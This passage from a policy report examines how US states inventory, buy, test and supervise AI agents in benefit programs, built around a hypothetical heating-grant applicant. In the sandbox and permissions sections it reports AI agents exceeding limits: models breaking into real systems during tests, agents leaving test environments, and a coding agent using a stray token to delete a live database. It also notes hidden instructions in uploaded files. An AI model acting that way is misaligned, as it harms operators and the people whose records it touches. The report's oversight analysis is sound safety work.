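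| Main exclusions | Databases, calculators, firewalls and similar tools | Fixed rules; systems that use only statistics or machine learning | Preparatory and narrow procedural tasks |
| What follows | A place in the inventory | More documents and the CIO's approval | An impact assessment and minimum standards |
| Tool that fills in the income | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk | Not high-risk |
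| Tool that closes files | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk | Disputed |

California's definition works well for software that produces a number but is an awkward fit for an agent, whose output may be a letter, a changed record or a long case summary. In its interviews, the California Department of Technology asked whether a system's output was simple and fed an immediate decision, or was "more complex" and formed part of a fuller review. Suppose an agent gives a caseworker a four-page summary of the cook's application, with the wrong income on page two. The program could describe the summary as complex output, although the caseworker may rely on it as heavily as on a score.

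All seven withdrawals were based partly on this point. Most look reasonable, such as those of traffic research tools and a security camera system whose automated features were off. The Department of Finance also withdrew a tool for analyzing bills.

An agency might also use the word "discretionary" to argue that the law doesn't cover software that applies a fixed income limit, since a caseworker doing the same job has little discretion. The California Department of Technology seems to reject that reading, at least for recommendations. Its first example of a high-risk system is AI that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits, where employees rely on the recommendation.

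Oregon's test is better for agents because a system can count as higher-risk based on the data it uses, regardless of its output. The State of Oregon's risk framework treats any AI that uses level 3, or "restricted", data as higher-risk. A tool that only collected pay stubs and checked them against the heating program's wage records would therefore probably need the CIO's approval in Oregon, while Texas would exempt it as preparatory.

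But Oregon's policy covers only generative and agentic AI, so it would probably exclude some of the older scoring tools among California's six systems as pure statistics or fixed rules. California's approach would probably not cover a form-builder agent that answers customers' questions. A state could find both kinds of system by combining the two approaches and treating a use as high-risk if it either scores people or can reach their restricted data.

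### When a listed tool becomes an agent

Even a good definition is hard to apply when a system or its role changes after an agency has classified it. NASCIO observes in its report on agents that agencies sometimes give an unchanged tool more responsibility.

The inventory entry for EDD's fraud software, for example, describes a system that helps EDD decide when to ask a claimant for more information. Suppose EDD gave the software permission to send those requests itself, and then to suspend payment if nobody replied within ten days. The software would now be acting like an agent, but most of the entry would still be accurate, including the name, the vendor, the data and the people affected. EDD might not have to describe the change until the next annual survey, and the employee completing it could do so only if they knew about the new permission.

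Oregon can catch some of these changes sooner because it requires review of new AI features in existing products, but new permissions are harder to catch. If the heating program lets an approved summarizing tool write to the case system, the vendor hasn't added a feature, and the agency may not think of the change as a new use. The April draft of Oregon's procedure would have covered this change because it applied to agencies that "materially modify" AI systems. The final procedure from Oregon Enterprise Information Services omits that phrase and sets out its review steps for "proposed new uses". Restoring "materially modify" would be an easy fix.

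Agents that employees build themselves are harder to count. Office software increasingly lets a caseworker describe a task in ordinary language and get a working agent, without a purchase or an IT project. In Oregon's 2025 draft inventory, a single row for the state's human services and health agencies covers 150 paid ChatGPT licenses, plans to buy 850 more, and an estimated 500 or more users of the free version. If the agencies bought the additional licenses and a tenth of the 1,000 licensed users each built one agent, the inventory would still have one row for 100 agents.

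Oregon requires agencies that develop custom AI software in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, to do so in an environment that EIS has approved. That should help EIS find these agents. But the policy doesn't specify whether each agent gets its own registry entry. If a state required a full form for every agent, including those that only tidy meeting notes, it would soon have a backlog or many unreported agents.

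Inventories also list systems one at a time, while agents can work in chains. California requires a separate submission for each high-risk system. For example, the heating program's agent might request the cook's wages from another department's agent, receive a figure of $3,400, and pass it to a third agent that drafts letters. The inventory might describe the three as "retrieves wage data", "prepares files" and "drafts correspondence". A reader couldn't tell from these descriptions, though all are true, that the agents together can produce a denial.

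### Fields that would catch an agent

Neither published inventory has a column for permissions, level of autonomy or changes after approval. Some of California's entries describe how employees can override a recommendation, which gives a rough idea of autonomy. Oregon has better questions on its other forms.

Agencies filling out the AI Use Form from Oregon Enterprise Information Services must state whether they can turn the AI off. They must also tick a box called "Decision Automation" if the system directly issues decisions or actions without required human review. One of the form's examples is "auto-closure", which is what happened to the cook's file. The April draft of the form also had agencies describe the system's outputs, with "actions" as one example.

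Oregon's disclosure for public-facing systems includes a log of changes to models, data, prompts, guardrails and controls. New permissions might count as a change to "controls", though an agency could argue otherwise. For restricted data, agencies must also document how the data moves between AI components and data sources, and regularly review who has access. These records would contain much of what an inspector needs, but the policy doesn't require agencies to copy them into the registry.

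The table lists the fields that would make an agent visible. "Exists" means Oregon or California already collects the information somewhere. "Proposed" means neither state's inventory or forms have a dedicated field for it.

| Field | What it would reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | A new model under the same product name | Exists, in Oregon's disclosure |
| Points where a person reviews the work | Steps that nobody checks | Exists, in Oregon's disclosure |
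| Actions without required human review | Automatic denials and closures | Exists, as a box on Oregon's form |
| Ability to turn the AI off | Whether staff could stop it | Exists, on Oregon's form |
| Dated log of changes | A system that differs from the one the state approved | Exists, in Oregon's disclosure for public-facing systems |
| Permissions: what it can read, change, send or close | A summarizing tool that can now edit records | Proposed |
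| Autonomy for each action: alone, with approval, or never | An agent that sends letters alone but needs approval to deny | Proposed |
| Date of the last new permission, and who approved it | A tool that became an agent after its review | Proposed |
| Builder and underlying platform | Agents that employees made in office software | Proposed |
| Other agents it calls or that call it | Chains that cross programs or departments | Proposed |

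Recording how much autonomy the system has for each action would be more useful than giving the whole system a single score. The heating program's agent might request documents by itself, need approval to deny an application, and have no power to approve one, and an overall rating of "medium" would not show these differences.

With the proposed fields, the agent's entry could show that it reads wage records and uploaded pay stubs, fills in the income, and places files in the queue. The entry could also show that on March 3 a manager allowed the agent to close unanswered files without approval. An auditor who sorted the registry by the date of the last new permission would find that change in minutes and could then ask to see the files the agent had closed since.

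Recording agents' permissions in the inventory would add paperwork, but agencies could avoid much of it by exporting the permissions from the software's access settings, which an administrator has to update anyway before an agent can do anything new. They could also skip the extra fields for agents that only read public information or work on the builder's own documents. An agent that can change a record about someone else, send that person a message or close their case would still need a full entry.

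Security is a more serious objection, because a public list of every database an agent can reach would help someone trick the agent into fetching other people's files. The state could publish the types of action an agent can take and keep the technical details in the internal registry. The cook could then learn that an agent can close her file without a criminal learning which systems it connects to. California's refusal to release any of its generative AI inventory goes much further than that risk seems to require.

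## What must a vendor prove before a state buys an agent?

A state has the most power over a vendor before it signs a contract, when it can ask for details that its AI inventory leaves out, such as which records an agent can change. So far, states have asked for little. California makes bidders disclose generative AI, and its governor has ordered officials to recommend a vendor certification, a formal statement that a company meets set standards. Oregon is working out what counts as an adequate outside safety review.

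### Why purchasing is a strong lever

Outside companies are central to many of the projects described earlier, including Virginia's review of its regulations and Alaska's portal. A purchasing officer doesn't need a new statute to ask them for test results, access to logs or a promise to fix mistakes. If a company refuses, the state can buy from another one.

A large state's terms can also spread to other states. According to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), a law firm's briefing, companies that build compliance systems for California typically use them everywhere. That is plausible for a policy on illegal content, which a company has to write only once. It is less likely for an accuracy test, because another state's heating program may have different rules, such as counting vacation pay as income.

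Most AI contracts make little use of this power. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analyzed more than 1,000 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent addressed transparency, 3 percent cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability.

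Those percentages count provisions, not contracts, so they may exaggerate the problem. A contract with 40 clauses on invoices and one strong clause on logs would score badly but still protect the state. The share of contracts with no accountability clause would be more informative.

The date a contract is signed matters more for agents than for most software. Some of the contracts Kim and Kesari studied last a decade or more, and agencies also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts. Suppose the heating program signed a ten-year contract for case software in 2020, and the vendor adds an agent in 2027. The program never negotiated terms for an agent and may have to wait until 2030 to demand them.

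States also buy together. One state runs the competition and negotiates a contract, which other states and local governments can then adopt without repeating the process. The National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO) often organizes these purchases. Kim and Kesari warn that joint purchases can lock many governments into the same weak terms. But good terms spread just as easily, including to small states without a lawyer who specializes in AI.

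### California's disclosure rule

California already requires nearly anyone who bids to sell to the state to give written notice if they intend to supply generative AI or use it in their work, even if it comes from another company. This is the main duty in the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Under the department's *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025), generative AI rules have applied to both technology and other purchases since February 20, 2025. The state's general contract terms now include language on generative AI too.

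The notice prompts a purchasing officer to ask more questions, which is useful when a vendor has put a chatbot inside an accounting package. But whether a product triggers the notice depends on its technology rather than what it can do, so a tool that drafts letters and an agent that closes files would both trigger it.

Disclosure also has little effect if the state does not act on the answers. Eyragon, an editor at the trade publication Industry Insider, reported that when California introduced an earlier disclosure form, officials told vendors that the state would not use it to disqualify them. That probably encouraged honest answers, but it also meant that the form collected information without screening vendors.

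### California's planned certification

California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, 2026, is more ambitious. It gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until July 28, to recommend to the governor new certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against misuse of their technology.

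The order lists subjects for the certifications to cover, including illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models that display harmful bias, and violations of civil rights such as unlawful surveillance or discrimination. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention accuracy or agents. The heating program's vendor could truthfully certify everything on the list and still sell an agent that reads the cook's income as $3,400.

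The order only requires officials to send recommendations, which the state "may" then add to its contracting process where existing purchasing law allows. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) makes the order sound stronger than it is by describing California as "requiring" vendors to address bias and civil rights violations.

As of early December 2026, the recommendations do not appear to be public, and no certification appears to be in force. The departments may still have met their deadline, because the order does not require them to publish what they send the governor.

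Progress has been more visible on other parts of the order, which told officials to give employees access to vetted AI tools and to pilot a service that helps residents find government programs. StateScoop reported that by September, agencies had access to Anthropic's Claude tools and the state had launched AskCA, an AI assistant for residents. California may therefore be expanding its use of AI faster than it is setting conditions for the companies that supply it.

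Even if the state adopted the certification, an agent bought last year could stay in use without one because, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, the order does not tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, so the cook could not sue under it if an agency skipped the certification.

Newsom also asked for recommendations on when to suspend or exclude contractors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Waiting for a court ruling is fair to the company, but a case can take years, and the state might sign several contracts with the same vendor in the meantime.

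### The review of federal blacklists

N-5-26 also requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer concludes that a designation is improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the company.

*California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, calls this the most consequential part of the order and links it to a dispute over Anthropic. The Department of Defense had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. The order covers only "new" designations, so it isn't clear whether it applies to Anthropic's designation.

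The case for the clause is that a federal department should not be able to remove a supplier from California's market over an unrelated disagreement. But a designation could reflect a real security problem that federal officials cannot fully explain in public. The order doesn't define "improper", so the decision rests on one official's judgment. The clause affects who may sell to the state but doesn't change what vendors must prove about their agents.

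### Oregon's order on outside review

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek signed Executive Order 26-26 on September 23, 2026. It directs the state CIO to develop criteria for adequate third-party review of AI safety, according to the governor's press release, published in Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026). The order concerns state government's purchase and use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

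Outside review is stronger proof than a vendor's own statement because someone other than the seller examines the product. But a frontier model is often only one part of an agent. The heating program might buy its agent from a small company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google. A reviewer could find that the model refuses to help with weapons and resists most hacking attempts. Those findings would be useful, but they would not show whether the company had told its agent to leave out vacation pay.

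The CIO could solve this by writing separate criteria for the finished agent. These criteria would fit well with the testing standards that Oregon's AI policy promised in June, if the CIO's office has finished the standards by then.

The order also directs the state to assess whether it is viable to require a kill switch, a means of stopping a model or agent at once, for frontier models. Oregon has not made this a requirement. The state will have to consider its own agents separately from the models they run on, because a contract can reasonably give Oregon the power to stop its agents but could hardly make a company turn off a model that millions of other customers use.

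The CIO's proposal is due within 90 days, by December 22, 2026. The governor must reassess the need for the order every three months, so the first reassessment is due at about the same time. Frequent reassessment makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a vendor may not want to pay for a review if the requirement could disappear before the review is finished. Kotek describes the safeguards as a stopgap until the legislature and Congress pass comprehensive standards, and a statute would give vendors more certainty.

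### Who could do the reviews

California may eventually supply the reviewers that Oregon and other buyers need. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside review of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for the state to certify independent verification organizations, which examine AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

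According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, an ordinary auditor would check whether a system meets the minimum requirements of state law, while an independent verification organization would check whether it goes well beyond them. The organization would consider how reliable the system is in operation, what harm foreseeable misuse could cause, and whether the risk is appropriate for the people affected.

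That approach would suit a benefits agent. An error rate of 3 percent might be acceptable in a tool that sorts newsletters, but not in one that refuses heating grants. The legislature later gave the work to a different agency than the July bill had named, so other details may also have changed.

The July version of SB 813 did not require any company to undergo a review, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. A state purchasing office could give companies a reason to be reviewed by requiring every company bidding to supply a benefits agent to submit a recent report from a verification organization. The office could do this even though the bill is about companies that develop or deploy AI, not about what agencies buy.

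Buyers can't yet ask for a review by a verification organization that California has approved. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on September 18, gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for these organizations, which then have to apply. The order's other deadline, December 1, 2027, appears to concern the auditor registry, judging by the section numbers in Legiplex's copy of AB 1405. A state that wants an outside review of an agent next spring will have to choose a reviewer without California's help.

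An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to have independent audits every year, StateScoop reported. A purchasing officer in any state could ask for the results as evidence, though they would concern the developer and its models, not a benefits agent built on them.

N-9-26 also asked for advice on whether California should go further, including whether verification organizations should work inside frontier developers' labs, whether they should check the companies' safety reports, and whether the state should require a kill switch. The advice was due on November 16, and the governor released it two days later.

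The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a proven way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

Under the recommendations, the state would also license verification organizations and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. A reviewer would face the same pressure if the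 heating program's vendor picked and paid it. The program could avoid this by choosing the reviewer itself and adding the fee to the contract price.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another CalMatters story, reports that Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for the bills. Newsom is about to leave office, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, called the November report "a starting point that I will build on".

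An emergency shutdown power would also create a new risk for agencies. If California ordered a developer to turn off a model in January, a heating program that relied on it could lose its agent in its busiest month. The program's contract would need to cover this.

### What the contract should cover

Few states have standard contract terms for AI. *Research Revisited* (2025), a survey by the National Association of State Technology Directors (NASTD), covered 36 states and one territory in October 2025. About ten of them (27 percent) had preferred contract language for AI, up from 9 percent in the previous survey, and about 23 (62 percent) were considering it. California did not take part.

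Even the ten states that answered yes may have no contract terms on agents. The survey question gave data use and cybersecurity as examples of contract language, so a state could answer yes without having terms on what software may do by itself. The federal government is also adding AI terms to its contracts. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that these terms would take effect on October 19.

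The table suggests terms for the heating program's agent. They are not quotations from any state's contract.

| Subject | What the vendor would promise | Problem it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | A record of every action, with the document and model version behind it, which the state owns | Nobody can tell where the $3,400 came from |
| Model changes | Advance notice, and no automatic actions until the new version passes the program's test | An agent that worked in October starts making mistakes in December |
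| Data use | No training on applicants' records, including by subcontractors | The cook's wages end up in another company's product |
| Incident notice | A warning to every customer within a fixed time after the vendor finds a serious error | Another state discovers the vacation-pay mistake first |
| Liability | An agreed error rate, and payment for finding and fixing mistakes above it | The program pays to recheck hundreds of files |
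| Exit | All files, logs and agent notes in a form another system can read, plus help during the switch | The program cannot leave a bad vendor in winter |

Program staff need a log of what the agent did, for example that on January 9 it opened a pay stub, entered $3,400 and moved the file. Vendors may object that logs would reveal trade secrets, but a record like this doesn't have to show how the model works inside. The vendor should keep the log for at least as long as an applicant can appeal, even if the contract ends sooner.

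The term on model changes is harder for a small vendor to promise, because the company that develops the underlying model may retire it on its own schedule. A realistic version would require the vendor to tell the program as soon as it learns of a retirement. The program could then let the agent keep filling in forms but have caseworkers approve every action until the new version passes.

Contract terms about data have at least some official support in California. N-5-26 directed officials to publish a toolkit, including special contract provisions, to help agencies collect less personal data. A heating program could use such provisions to let an agent search only applicants' wage records.

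A contract should require vendors to report less severe incidents than a safety law does. California's November recommendations would have developers report critical safety incidents, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, within 48 hours instead of 15 days. An agent that miscounts vacation pay would not qualify, although thousands of families could lose their grants if 20 states used it. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report any error that could change what someone receives.

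Liability terms achieve little unless the contract defines what counts as a mistake. A vendor that promised only "commercially reasonable" performance could argue that misreading an unusual pay stub met that standard. Suppose the contract instead allows five income errors per 1,000 applications, and the agent makes 30 that lead to refusals. To find them, the program has to recheck all 300 of its refusals. At 20 minutes each, that takes 100 hours and costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. If the average grant is $500, the program also owes the 30 families $15,000 in total.

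A total of $20,000 is small compared with the median state AI contract, which Kim and Kesari put at about $1 million. A vendor could insure against it or include it in the price. The total leaves out what a family went through without heat, which a state contract with a vendor is unlikely to cover. Liability for the $20,000 would still give the vendor a reason to test unusual pay stubs before the agency does.

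A contract can also provide a faster remedy than a statute. A clause could let the heating program suspend the agent the same day and stop paying for it, without the 60-day wait in the Texas AI law.

### Certification by the vendor or testing by the buyer

Certification costs little and can cover things a buyer cannot easily see, such as how a company protects its training data. It also puts the company on record, so if the statement is false, the state has a stronger case for ending the contract than if it had relied on a sales presentation.

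California's planned certification concerns a company's policies and safeguards, which do not guarantee that its agent will work well. The vendor also has a strong interest in the agent being judged capable. To find out whether an agent can do a particular job, the agency has to try it on that job.

The heating program could give each bidder's agent the same 200 past applications, with the names removed. If 2 percent of pay stubs include a vacation payout, a random sample of 50 pay stubs has about a 36 percent chance of containing none. In that case, an agent that misread every payout could score perfectly, so the program should add 20 or 30 pay stubs with payouts to the test.

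The state should also keep some of the test cases secret for later use, because a vendor that has seen them can adjust its agent to pass.

Buyer testing takes caseworkers' time, and many state AI offices are too short-staffed to help. Few benefit offices could tell whether a hidden instruction in an uploaded document would make the agent open other people's files, so most need an outside security reviewer. States that buy together could split the cost of the reviewer and share most of the test cases, changing the expected answers where their income rules differ.

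If a program can require only one kind of proof, the test on the program's own cases seems best, because only that test would have caught the cook's $3,400.

A serious objection to all such requirements is that they favor large companies. If an outside review cost $50,000, it would have used up a third of what Virginia paid Vulcan, then a new startup. A large firm such as Deloitte could have spread the same cost over dozens of customers. The requirements could therefore leave a state with fewer bidders and higher prices.

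Kim and Kesari's proposals would reduce this problem. They recommend stricter reviews for riskier systems, following approaches in San José and Colorado, and a standard fact sheet that every AI vendor would complete before winning or renewing a contract. A startup selling a tool that tidies meeting notes might then need only the fact sheet, while one selling an agent that can close benefit cases would face the full review. It is hard to argue that applicants should accept more risk because the company is small.

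A state can also pay for the review, or accept one that another state has already paid for. Testing by the buyer is easier on small firms than certification, because the agency does most of the work. It could even help them win contracts, since a startup with no reputation or compliance department can still get more of the 200 applications right than a well-known competitor.

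## How are agents tested, limited and stopped?

Testing agents on past applications can help a heating program choose one. The agent then works on live files, perhaps for years, while its vendor changes the model and employees use it for new tasks. Oregon's rules cover nearly every stage of the agent's use, but many are optional.

Two sets of nonbinding advice cover some of the same topics. The first is NASCIO's report on agents, which recommends eight security practices from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a group that publishes lists of common software risks. The second is a playbook that the Urban Institute published on August 19, 2026.

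*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimize known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. The advice is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a state agency making a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits, not for an agency that only buys a general chatbot for its staff.

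The playbook describes its recommendations as "goals to strive for". A small team can focus on those that fit its agent's risks, as long as it writes down what it left out and why, and plans to close the gaps later. If the heating program's record showed in October that nobody was checking closed files, its managers could hardly claim in February that they couldn't have foreseen the problem.

The table shows which safeguards agencies must follow. The Texas, Kentucky and Montana entries refer to the laws described earlier. Virginia's 2024 order leaves the details of these safeguards to the state's technology agency.

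| Stage | Required | Only recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Oregon, for custom-built systems | NASCIO | Oregon, for agents bought ready-made |
| Testing before launch | Oregon, a written plan; Texas, a record of performance | Urban Institute | Oregon's pass mark |
| Narrow permissions | Oregon, for restricted data | Oregon, for other uses; NASCIO | How narrow |
| Human approval | Oregon, Kentucky and Montana, in different forms | NASCIO, for high-risk actions | In Montana, when the review must happen |
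| Logs | Oregon, for restricted data | Oregon, for other uses; NASCIO | How long to keep them |
| Monitoring | Oregon, a written plan | NASCIO | How often to check |
| Shutdown | Texas, through its code of ethics | Oregon, NASCIO | In Oregon, who can stop the agent |

### The sandbox

An agent should start in a sandbox, where it cannot touch live records or write to real people. Oregon's AI policy requires custom AI systems to use a sandbox or development environment approved by EIS, the state CIO's office. The rule doesn't cover agents that agencies buy ready-made, so an agency could connect one to live records on the first day unless EIS added a condition when it reviewed the purchase.

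NASCIO recommends that agents always run their tools and code in a sandbox, even after launch, with strict controls on where the agents can send data.

Recent incidents at AI companies show why the isolation has to be real. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic's September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. According to Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue*, four major AI labs disclosed over the summer that agents had left test environments. An agency therefore has to block the agent's connections to real systems, because telling an agent that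 it is in a test won't protect anyone if it can still send email. Someone also has to watch the test and be able to end it.

A realistic sandbox needs realistic files, which creates a privacy problem. Oregon requires a development environment that holds restricted data to be as secure as the live system. Its risk framework also suggests testing with synthetic, or invented, records. These are safer, but the people who write them tend to include only the complications they already know about. If nobody thinks to include a vacation payout, the agent will pass the test and first encounter one in the cook's real pay stub. The program could reduce this risk by copying odd features of real files, such as a payout line or a second surname, into the invented ones.

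### Testing on past cases

For uses that affect rights or safety, Oregon will probably require an agency's testing plan to include a pass mark and tests of fairness, privacy and resistance to attack.

That mark depends on how many files the agent is tested on. Suppose the heating program wants an error rate below 1 percent and tests its agent on 200 past files. An agent that gets exactly 1 percent of files wrong would still have a 13 percent chance of a perfect score. After a perfect score, the program could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1.5 percent. To be as confident that it was below 1 percent, the program would need about 300 files without a mistake.

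The program has to test what the agent does as well as what it reads. Testing it on old pay stubs shows whether it gets the income right, but not how it reacts when a letter comes back undelivered or a document arrives under another name. Employees could play the applicants in the sandbox, sending late replies and wrong documents, and then check how each file ended up. They should run each case several times, because the same agent can take different steps on the same file.

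### Narrow permissions

NASCIO advises states to treat agents as "powerful but untrusted by default". Its first recommendation is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. For example, an agent that checks wages could read the wage records but not change them.

Oregon requires least privilege when AI uses restricted data, and the model can see only the data fields it needs. For other uses, narrow permissions are an optional safeguard in the risk framework.

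Someone who knows the program well has to choose those fields. If a privacy rule limits the agent to the total on the cook's pay stub, $3,400, the agent cannot tell that $900 of it was for unused vacation, and the rule would cause the mistake.

Limiting the agent's own account may not be enough either. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article, describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. An AI coding agent hit a login problem while working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of a system. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups. The founder was still restoring service thirty hours later.

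Least privilege therefore has to cover every key an agent can find, including those its owner didn't mean it to have. Several of NASCIO's other recommendations would limit the damage when least privilege fails.

**Short-lived credentials** expire quickly and work only for a particular user or session, so one forgotten in an old file would be useless. They do not stop an agent from misusing a credential that is still valid.

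**Limits on use and spending** slow an agent down or stop it when it does too much. Suppose the heating program's agent normally closes ten files a day and the program limits it to 20. If a faulty update makes the agent try to close 400, it stops at 20, and the other 380 applications stay open. The limit would not have helped the cook, whose file would have been one of the usual ten.

**Checks before execution** compare an agent's plan with security and policy rules. Ordinary software can do much of this. One useful rule would block every case closure while the mailroom holds documents that nobody has matched to a file. That would have kept the cook's application open, because her pay stub was waiting there under her married name. Such rules cost little to run and apply consistently, but someone has to anticipate the problem before writing one.

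NASCIO also wants agents to use only approved tools and to fail safely when a request is ambiguous. An agent that can't tell whether two surnames belong to the same person should ask a caseworker instead of guessing.

Oregon agencies that want to use restricted data must document a safeguard for each risk on OWASP's list for applications built on large language models. NASCIO drew on a separate OWASP list for agents. Oregon could require agencies to address that list too by adding a sentence to its rules.

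### What human reviewers can catch

NASCIO recommends human approval for destructive or sensitive actions, such as deleting data, transferring funds and publishing content. A benefits agency would have to add closing an application to that list. A security officer might reasonably rate closing the cook's application as harmless, because it deletes nothing and a caseworker can reopen the application with a few clicks.

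States that require human review often leave it unclear what the reviewer should do. For low-risk internal uses, Oregon has reviewers scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if they were wrong. This is sensible, but it works only if reviewers know which facts those are.

The State of Oregon's *Copilot General Usage Procedure* tells managers to agree with their employees on what counts as appropriate review. This works for meeting notes, because the people in the meeting know what matters. But two offices could set very different standards for the same kind of document.

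The problem extends beyond Oregon. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that existing guidance often tells people to check AI output but specifies little to look for beyond factual mistakes and obvious bias. The group also wants reviewers to check for omissions. A summary of the cook's application could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the vacation payout.

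Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything, and Oregon accepts it for some repetitive tasks. The following invented numbers show how little protection a small random sample gives.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and gets 20 of them, or 1 percent, wrong. Employees review a random 5 percent, or 100 actions, which contain one error on average. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see, about 19 errors a day go uncaught, or 4,800 in a year of 250 working days.

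Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 actions are risky ones, such as denials, closures and income entries, and that they contain 12 of the 20 errors. The table compares four ways of reviewing the agent's work, assuming each action takes three minutes to review.

| Actions reviewed each day | Staff hours | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
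| 100 of the risky ones | 5 | 6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| All 200 risky ones | 10 | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| All 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Reviewers catch six times as many errors in the same five hours if they look only at risky actions. If they review all the risky actions, about ten errors a day still get through, but most are in actions that matter less, such as sending a reminder twice.

The result depends on what the agency considers risky. If it counted only denials and closures as risky, nobody would have checked the income entry on the cook's form, which looked like routine data entry.

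Random samples are still useful for measuring the agent's error rate. If a new model raised the rate from 1 to 5 percent, the daily sample of 100 would contain about five errors instead of one, and employees would probably notice within days. An agency that reviewed only risky actions could miss a new problem among the others. The heating program could review all the risky actions and a small random sample of the rest.

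Reviewers may spot fewer than the assumed 80 percent of errors, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A caseworker checking the work of an agent that gets 99 files out of 100 right is in much the same position.

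Reviewers also tend to follow an AI system's suggestions. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82 to 46 percent.

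Neither experiment involved caseworkers, and comparing an income figure with a pay stub is probably easier than reading a mammogram. But if reviewers of the heating program's risky actions caught only half the errors, 14 a day would get through instead of about 10.

The program could measure its reviewers' accuracy by slipping ten files with known mistakes into the review queue each week and counting how many they catch. It would remove the files they missed before anyone acted on them. It could also hide the agent's income figure until the caseworker had entered her own, which would take longer but would stop her from simply agreeing with it.

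Weak review can do serious damage when software repeats a mistake, because software can process cases much faster than a caseworker. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) reports that a Michigan system with inadequate human oversight wrongly accused about 40,000 residents of fraud.

### Logs and monitoring

NASCIO recommends detailed, tamper-proof records of what agents do, meaning that neither the agent nor the people responsible for it can change the records afterward. This is important for agents that can edit case files. If the agent corrected the cook's income from $3,400 to $2,500 after refusing her, the file would look as if the agency had refused her with the correct income on record.

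When AI handles restricted data, Oregon requires logs of all access, requests to the model and use of data. It also bars vendors from keeping that data after processing it. Both rules make sense, but together they leave the state with the only record of what the AI did with the data. If the heating program's logging failed for a week in January, the vendor could not reconstruct what its agent had read.

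For other uses, logs are optional. A low-risk agent that tidies meeting notes may not need any, but the agency should decide whether to keep logs before launch, because it can't recover records of earlier activity if none were kept.

Someone also has to review the logs. Under Oregon's AI policy, the state will connect AI monitoring to its Security Operations Center, which handles cybersecurity. That team might notice an agent that suddenly opens 5,000 files at night, but is unlikely to notice one that opens the right file with permission and misreads a pay stub.

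The heating program therefore has to monitor results as well as security. It could count denials and closures each day and look into sudden changes. It could also have the agent process the same 300 old files in the sandbox every night. If the agent got all of them right on Monday and missed six on Tuesday, the vendor probably changed something.

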